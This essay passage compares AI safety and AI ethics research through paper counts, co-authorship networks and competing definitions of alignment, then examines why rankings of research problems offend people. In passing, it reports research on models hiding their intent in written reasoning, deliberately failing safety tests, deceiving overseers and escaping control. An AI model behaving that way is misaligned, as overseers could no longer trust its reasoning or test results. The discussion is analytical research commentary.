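| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
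| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Safety as a share of all papers | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Ethics as a share of safety and ethics together | 90% | 49% |

Research on present harms did not shrink. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the conferences nearly tripled in size, and ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of all papers throughout. But ethics fell from nine-tenths of the combined ethics and safety papers in 2020 to half in 2025, so people in AI ethics could reasonably feel crowded out. They have more reason to at the seven conferences on machine learning and language, where ethics had fallen to 4.2 per cent of papers by 2025, against 6.4 per cent for safety. Whether ethics would have grown faster without the rise of safety is unknown. Safety may have drawn its new researchers from ordinary machine learning, which is far larger than both.

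The study also supports part of the counter-complaint. Silva and Oduro classified 72 per cent of the safety papers as interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave, or alignment training. Only 28 of 2,182 were mainly about AI control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. By this count, even most safety research is not directly about catastrophe. But people hoping to prevent takeover also work on interpretability and alignment training, and they often publish outside conferences, as most of the researchers in the earlier disputes did.

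In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how much safety and ethics researchers collaborate, using co-authorship data from 6,442 papers at twelve conferences. They limited their network to the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same category. A safety researcher could be connected to an ethics researcher within five co-authorship links in 16.9 per cent of cases, compared with 21.5 per cent if the labels had been assigned at random.

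This is good evidence of separation, though the gap may be narrower than the headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller found that 51 per cent of the authors in the network had used terms from both fields. They also found that a few people connect the two communities, but much of this comes from how scientists collaborate in general. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields, compared with 53 per cent when the labels were shuffled.

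The study covers co-authorship, though people sometimes describe it as a study of citations. Researchers can read and cite people they never write papers with. Separation between safety and ethics researchers also isn't evidence that one field distracts from the other. If the fields draw on different people, a new safety paper takes little away from ethics. To detect distraction, someone would have to follow individual researchers over time and count how many left one field for the other.

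### Three things called alignment

Even with unlimited money and attention, the two groups might still want different things from the same model. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that the groups do, and that the word "alignment" hides the difference. They ask of any definition what is being aligned and what it is being aligned to, and find three ideals in the literature.

| Ideal | An AI is misaligned if | What researchers try to align | To what |
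|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | It does less well than it could at what people want it to do | Behaviour that can be measured on particular tasks | The developer's intentions |
| Social judiciousness | It creates, continues or worsens harmful trends in society | AI as people actually use it | A moral or social standard from outside |
| Takeover avoidance | It works towards undesirable effects in the world | The goals of very capable future systems | Goals that do not lead to takeover |

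The company's accounting agent can satisfy one ideal and fail another. It is reliable if it pays the right suppliers on time, but it might still learn from old records to demand more paperwork from suppliers in poor districts, which would be a failure of social judiciousness. It could also meet both ideals while quietly acquiring money and passwords for some purpose of its own. Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment doesn't quite match any of these three criteria, because it concerns only whether an AI is trying to help.

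Jha and colleagues claim that these ideals compete, and that an intervention can advance one while setting back another. Their main example is reducing "hallucinations", the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. The argument goes like this:

1. People repeat a model's false statements, which spreads misinformation. Reducing these statements therefore serves social judiciousness, and it makes the model more reliable too.
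2. A model that makes fewer such errors is more competent, and may also understand its own situation better, including whether someone is testing it.
3. If the model has bad aims, this understanding helps it deceive its overseers or deliberately do badly on a test.
4. So, for someone trying to avoid takeover, fewer hallucinations may be undesirable unless developers also take specific countermeasures.

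The second step is doubtful because it depends on how developers reduce the errors. Suppose two methods each cut false statements from 10 per cent of answers to 5 per cent. One teaches the model to admit when it does not know something, and leaves its ability to recognise tests unchanged. The conflict arises only with the other method, which doubles that ability by giving the model much more knowledge about the world and about AI research.

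The example leaves out that reducing hallucinations could also help alignment research. People who hope to use early AI for that research need its answers to be true, and Wentworth feared that such an AI would produce convincing nonsense. Companies will also pay to reduce hallucinations anyway, as Critch said of robustness, so one more researcher on the problem may hardly change how capable models become.

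### Five recommendations

Jha and colleagues make five recommendations to researchers:

1. **Separate policy aims from technical ones.** Preventing people from gradually losing influence to AI is a policy aim, while making a chatbot flatter its users less is a technical one. Less flattery might protect people from false beliefs. But if developers achieve it by letting the model overrule its users, they may gain too much power over what people think.
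2. **Acknowledge differences of method.** Research on takeover has to speculate about systems that do not exist, which some critics consider illegitimate. Predicting AI's effects on society takes speculation as well, so the difference is one of degree.
3. **Match reviewers to the subject.** Authors should state what they are aligning and to what, and conferences should have separate tracks and reviewers for the different kinds of alignment.
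4. **Use narrower terms.** A researcher who studies the apparent preferences of a current model could call this "preference alignment". Readers could then dispute the experiment without first agreeing about takeover.
5. **Explain the differences to policymakers.** The European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent, but what it says about audits does not distinguish these ideals. Checking a model for racial bias and checking whether it can copy itself to another computer require quite different methods.

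The fourth recommendation also applies to work on present harms, where Jha and colleagues want researchers to separate the effects of bad data from those of malicious or oppressive use. Face recognition that often misidentifies dark-skinned people needs better data to reduce those errors, but better data could make police surveillance worse.

The third recommendation is nearly the opposite of what Roytburg and Miller want. They call for joint conference tracks, mixed review panels, and shared benchmarks that would, for example, test a model for both fairness and resistance to jailbreaks. Jha and colleagues consider unification premature because nobody has worked out whether the aims are compatible.

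Specialist reviewers are better at finding technical mistakes but less likely to notice a harm that their own field does not study. Silva and Oduro point to several papers that found toxicity filters and alignment training can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers were framed as ethics, so they may not have reached the people who build such tools. Including one reviewer from the other field seems worth the trouble for papers that propose a change to models already in use.

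### Whether the aims really conflict

One objection is that the ideals mostly converge in practice, and Jha and colleagues accept that they sometimes do. Filtering dangerous or biased material out of the training data may help with both takeover and social harm, with little loss of reliability. Independent audits may also help with both. TIME notes that audits have already uncovered bias in face recognition and might one day catch an AI that is escaping human control.

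Jha and colleagues reply that even audits can go wrong, because audits vary so much that an official might order a test for self-replication when the real concern was bias, or the reverse. They add that anyone who believes the ideals are broadly complementary needs a positive argument for it, and that they have found none in the published literature.

This reply is weaker than the rest of the paper. An official who orders the wrong audit can fix the mistake by ordering a second one. This shows that the two concerns need different tests and perhaps compete for money, but not that satisfying one makes the other harder to satisfy. The demand for a positive argument also applies to both sides. One real conflict is enough to refute the claim that the ideals never conflict, but refuting the claim that they rarely conflict would require counting cases.

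Their account of why people disagree is also a little too simple. They reason that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so those who give it low priority must find it implausible. But someone might find takeover plausible and still see no useful way to work against it, or feel a stronger duty to people whom AI is harming now.

Researchers have measured some conflicts between the ideals, most of them involving task reliability. Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that training a model to keep undesirable thoughts out of its written reasoning can cause it to hide its intent, so the model looks better but takeover becomes harder to prevent. They also note that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than GPT-4.5 on a test of facts about people, though companies had trained such models to reason better. The studies of African American English also show a conflict between fairness to users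 and a method meant to make models safer. Because toxic language is itself a present harm, this conflict is largely within work on present harms.

The conflict at the centre of the dispute, between reducing present harms and avoiding takeover, has so far been argued for but not measured. Jha and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They say that the concepts have to come first, and offer two questions for later experiments: how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase abilities useful for scheming, and whether models that understand their situation better are also better at deliberately failing safety tests.

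Developers could begin to answer the first question with existing models. They could take copies of one model, reduce false statements in each copy by a different method, and measure how well each distinguishes a test from ordinary use. If teaching a model to admit ignorance did not affect this ability, people worried about takeover would have no reason to object to that method, though they might still oppose others that make the model more knowledgeable.

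## Why a ranking is heard as a dismissal

Christiano accepted that one person should work on value corruption for every ten on motivation, yet Dai feared that Christiano's essay would stop people from looking into value corruption. Nanda first took Amodei's case for interpretability as a claim that no other approach would suffice, and later apologised. Dai and Nanda were both careful readers who knew the subject well. Such reactions arise partly because listeners routinely take a speaker to mean more than the words state. But some listeners understand a ranking correctly and still object, because they can lose money, recruits or standing as a result of it.

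### What a listener adds to the words

The standard account of how people convey more than they say comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice thought that people in conversation normally cooperate, so listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the conversation needs, to have evidence for it, to keep to the point and to be clear. If a remark seems to break one of these rules, listeners look for something the speaker could have meant that would make sense of it. Grice called this extra meaning an implicature. In one of his examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener may well suspect that the speaker thinks the friend might steal, although the reply doesn't state this.

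The rule that matters most for rankings is "be relevant". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives his example of a driver who mentions being low on petrol and hears that there is a station around the corner. The answer is only useful if the station is open, so the driver assumes that the speaker thinks it is. Now suppose a student asks which alignment problem to work on, and a researcher answers, "Motivation is the most urgent problem." The student might reason as follows:

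1. The researcher knows I am choosing a problem and wants to help.
2. The answer helps me only if urgency is a reason to choose motivation.
3. If another problem needed me more, the researcher would have told me.
4. So the researcher thinks I should work on motivation, and the other problems can wait.

The researcher did not state the conclusion. If the student had asked which problem would do the most harm if nobody solved it, the same answer would have been complete and implied nothing about careers. *The Gricean maxims*, a set of course notes, makes the rule more precise by requiring a statement to answer the question under discussion at least partly. An essay on a public forum often has no agreed question, so a reader who has been wondering what to work on will probably read it as an answer to that.

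The third step is the least reliable. Grice pointed out that a speaker sometimes cannot give all the information a listener needs without going beyond the evidence. A researcher who has never considered how many people should work on value corruption may leave the subject out for that reason. The student cannot tell whether the researcher has no view or believes that nobody should work on the problem.

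Experiments support part of this account. *The innuendo effect* (Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske, 2011) found that when people hear only good things about someone's warmth, say, and nothing about another relevant quality, such as competence, they infer bad things about the quality left out. These inferences also affected whether they thought the person would suit their group. This may be one reason disclaimers like Soares's often fail to reassure people. But the participants were judging people, so the experiments don't show that calling one research problem urgent makes anyone think less of another.

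*Logic and Conversation* also describes such implicatures as cancellable and "non-detachable". Because they are cancellable, the researcher can add "but value corruption needs people too" without contradiction. "Non-detachable" means that other words with the same content will usually imply the same thing, so replacing "most urgent" with "most pressing" or "top priority" would change very little. The researcher has to give the student more information instead.

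Even the order of a list can annoy people. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that he gave up looking for a good order because readers disagree about which points are obviously the most important, and some get loudly upset if he does not address theirs first.

### Competition for money and recruits

Suppose a foundation spends $6 million a year on motivation and $4 million on everything else. An influential essay persuades it to spend $8 million and $2 million instead. The other fields lose half their money, even if the essay's author never wanted that and every reader understood the argument. If the foundation's budget doubles to $20 million at the same time, the other fields' 20 per cent share is still $4 million. A ranking is likely to cause more resentment when budgets are fixed than when they are growing.

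People may also be more guarded when money is at stake. A commenter on *Some Basic Level of Mutual Respect*, an essay about criticism on the forum LessWrong, thought that when people's words affect how a group divides its resources, they need to do more to show they are not attacking anyone. The commenter contrasted a board meeting at a company worth billions with an undergraduate science class. This is plausible, but it is one person's view.

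Dai worried that a movement to solve the problems he cared about would create people whose identities, livelihoods and social status depended on having good solutions. Such people have a reason to resist a low ranking of their problem even when it is correct, so their annoyance is poor evidence that the ranking is wrong. But they may also know things about the problem that the person ranking it does not.

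A harsh judgement can be welcome if it comes with a demand for more resources. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) seems, from its title, to dismiss the whole field. He estimated that about 300 people worked on alignment, compared with perhaps 100,000 on machine learning, and explained why he doubted most of the main lines of alignment research. He thought Christiano's latest work relied too much on mathematical proof, when nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiment. Interpretability research often seemed to him like trying to make a nuclear reactor safe by doing basic physics two hours before someone starts it.

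The essay is less harsh than its title. Aschenbrenner wrote that he was really glad all this work was happening. He was very excited about the tests for AI models that Christiano's organisation was developing, and about a recent paper on detecting whether a model is honest. He also said that OpenAI's small alignment team was not a sign that the company was evil. One commenter thanked him for making this clear, but added that thanks should not be necessary.

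Another commenter called Aschenbrenner's essay candid and galvanising, agreed with about 80 per cent of it, and mainly disputed his claim that alignment can be solved. Aschenbrenner wanted billion-dollar projects and the best machine-learning researchers from outside the field, so people already working on alignment had little to lose from his proposals. That may partly explain the friendly replies, though a few comments aren't enough evidence to be sure.

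### Offence and standing

Dai's 2009 post "The Nature of Offense" tried to explain why some comments on LessWrong had offended people. It argues that giving offence means implying that a person or group has, or should have, low status, and that people take offence to defend the person's or group's status, out of fairness or self-interest. Others had blamed comments that treated someone as less than a person, analysed the reader's group from outside, or left the reader out of the intended audience. Dai thought his theory covered all of these. Being left out of the audience resembles having one's problem left out of the definition of "alignment".

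People can hear a ranking of problems as criticism of researchers even if it mentions none, because researchers usually choose their problems and choosing well is part of being good at research. If value corruption hardly matters, a person who has spent five years on it may seem to have poor judgement.

Dai's theory probably does not explain every kind of offence. One commenter pointed out that a stranger who shouted obscenities at a church picnic would offend people while lowering only his own status. Dai had found little research, and LessWrong's short reference entry *Offense* calls the link with status a hypothesis. Criticism may also harm the critic. In experiments, Koch and Obermaier found that people think worse of politicians who describe their opponents negatively. If the same is true of researchers, those who dismiss other people's work may find it harder to get people to consider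 their ranking, even if it is correct.

Concern about standing can also keep people quiet. In June 2022, Christiano answered Yudkowsky's list with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research commented that he had privately written his own list of disagreements, much of which matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" He suspected that people had been afraid to disagree until Christiano did.

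The student gave six reasons for hesitating to publish a reply, in order of importance. Turning his notes into a proper post would have taken too much work. Without a name in the field, he might look like a conceited newcomer who did not understand it. He also expected somebody better known to write a better reply, and felt anxious about publishing his thoughts at all. Fifth, the list had made him angry, and he was afraid his reply would be angrier than he thought right. The last reason, which he put at about 1 per cent of his hesitation, was that he had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture.

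Another commenter told Yudkowsky that when a respected leader calls other people's efforts useless, they stop proposing plans. That fits the student's second reason, but not his first. Somebody else guessed that the usual reasons for not publishing mattered more than fear of disagreeing with important people. One person's account is not enough to settle this, and those who were most afraid may not have commented. But the field would have lost something if Christiano had not written his post, because the student's list included points that Christiano's did not.

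One researcher advised ignoring what Yudkowsky thought of anyone and asking whether his claims were true. This is sensible for an individual, and the researcher said it helped him think for himself. It helps a newcomer less when their next job depends on what established people think.

### When the speaker does want others to stop

Soares thought that most plans missed the hard part, and Dai thought that solving some visible problems could do harm. Readers who took them to mean this were right, so there was no misunderstanding for better wording to correct. If Soares and Dai had softened these claims until nobody could object, they would have said something they did not believe.

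*Some Basic Level of Mutual Respect* quotes Benjamin Hoffman, who wrote in 2019 that people often offered him softer, "equivalent" wordings that left out important parts of his criticism. He wanted to be able to say both that an opinion was false and that the way people had arrived at it was untrustworthy. The essay argues that the hypothesis in such a claim is itself disrespectful, not just the wording. If respecting people means never questioning their competence or stated intentions, nobody can discuss whether a whole field is biased.

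Dai reached a similar conclusion during an argument about how to moderate LessWrong. He asked whether anyone had managed to rewrite a particular harsh comment so that it was just as critical but did not offend its target. He inferred from his theory of offence that this was impossible.

Too much politeness can also protect people who do not deserve it. *What just happened?* argues that people concerned about AI have let motivated reasoning and lies go unchallenged because they fear criticising powerful people and have a strong habit of assuming good faith. It says that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, got the benefit of the doubt for years. If this is right, it is a good argument for being blunt about the head of a company, but a weaker one for being blunt about a graduate student's choice of topic, because much less depends on that choice.

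Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, disputed the essay's claim that critics "just mean" that an opinion and the process behind it are faulty. He thought good criticism had to cause some offence. But a critic's words also suggest what should happen to the people criticised, who might have to apologise, lose influence or leave. Listeners have to guess which of these the critic wants.

Habryka's point also applies to rankings. A researcher working on value corruption who hears "Motivation is the most urgent problem" has to guess whether they should stop, apply for less money, or carry on. A speaker who wants them to stop should say so and explain why. The researcher may still be offended, but they can then dispute the actual claim, and people the speaker did not have in mind need not worry.

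### One sentence rewritten five ways

The researcher who told the student that motivation is the most urgent problem could have put it more clearly in several ways. The versions below make different claims, so nobody could honestly use all of them to express the same belief.

**"Of all the problems in alignment, motivation would do the most harm if nobody solved it."** This wording spells out what "urgent" means, so people can dispute the harm without arguing about deadlines. It keeps most of the original's force and is short enough to repeat. But it gives the student no advice about what to work on, and many listeners will assume that the biggest problem needs them most. It still ranks value corruption lower, which may annoy people who work on that problem.

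A speaker who says "Ten people should work on motivation for every one who works on value corruption" shows that they want somebody to work on both. Shlegeris did something similar when he proposed a share of safety research for control. But few speakers can justify such a precise number, and a ratio sounds more like a staffing plan than a warning. It also makes the competition between the two problems more obvious. If twenty people work on motivation and five on value corruption, the ratio implies that value corruption has three people too many.

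**"The next researcher who could do either would do more good on motivation."** The student needs to know this, and it does not imply that anyone should leave their present job. But it goes out of date as people act on it. If forty students read it in the same week, each will think they are the next researcher. It also does little to persuade a government or the public, who want to know how serious the danger is.

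**"If AI systems far more capable than people arrive within ten years, motivation should come first."** People who doubt the condition can accept this sentence without accepting the ranking, and the two sides can then discuss the forecast. Aschenbrenner used such a condition when he doubted that interpretability would be ready if powerful AI came soon, but was glad of it in case there was more time. However, doubters may ignore the warning. A speaker who is 95 per cent sure of the condition should also say so, since "if" suggests real uncertainty.

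**"I put motivation first, but I would change my mind if models trained on long tasks did not seek power when researchers gave them the chance."** People on the other side learn what evidence would help their case, and the ranking looks less like a permanent verdict on their field. This is also the longest version, and some listeners will hear the admission as weakness. The admission doesn't help if the speaker has chosen a test that nobody can carry out, or would find an excuse to ignore the result.

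Bluntness has some advantages that all five versions partly lose. One commenter in the 2022 discussion trusted Yudkowsky more because he obviously wasn't trying to look professional or impressive. "Nobody's on the ball" is much easier to remember than a sentence about 300 researchers and their methods. An author can keep a forceful title and qualify it early in the text, though this won't help people who read only the title.

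Some combinations are still fairly short. A speaker who accepted Christiano's ratio in 2018, when hardly anyone worked on value corruption, could have said, "Motivation is the bigger danger, but value corruption needs the next researcher more." That gives the student the right advice, but it would not completely satisfy Dai because it still ranks motivation as the bigger danger.

The effects of these versions are plausible but untested. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested how headlines affect the public, not how researchers hear a ranking of their own fields. In *How innuendo shapes impressions of task and intimacy groups*, Benson, Azizi and colleagues randomly assigned a total of 973 participants across three studies to read descriptions of groups that emphasised warmth, competence or general good qualities. An experimenter could adapt this design by giving researchers either the original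 sentence or one of the five versions, then asking how many people they think the speaker wants working on value corruption.

If many readers of the original but few readers of the ratio answered "none", that would support Grice's explanation. The experimenter could also ask how offensive the sentence was, and compare the answers of people who work on value corruption with those of people who work on neither problem. If both groups understood the sentence the same way but only those working on value corruption took offence, the cause would more likely be competition or standing than misunderstanding.
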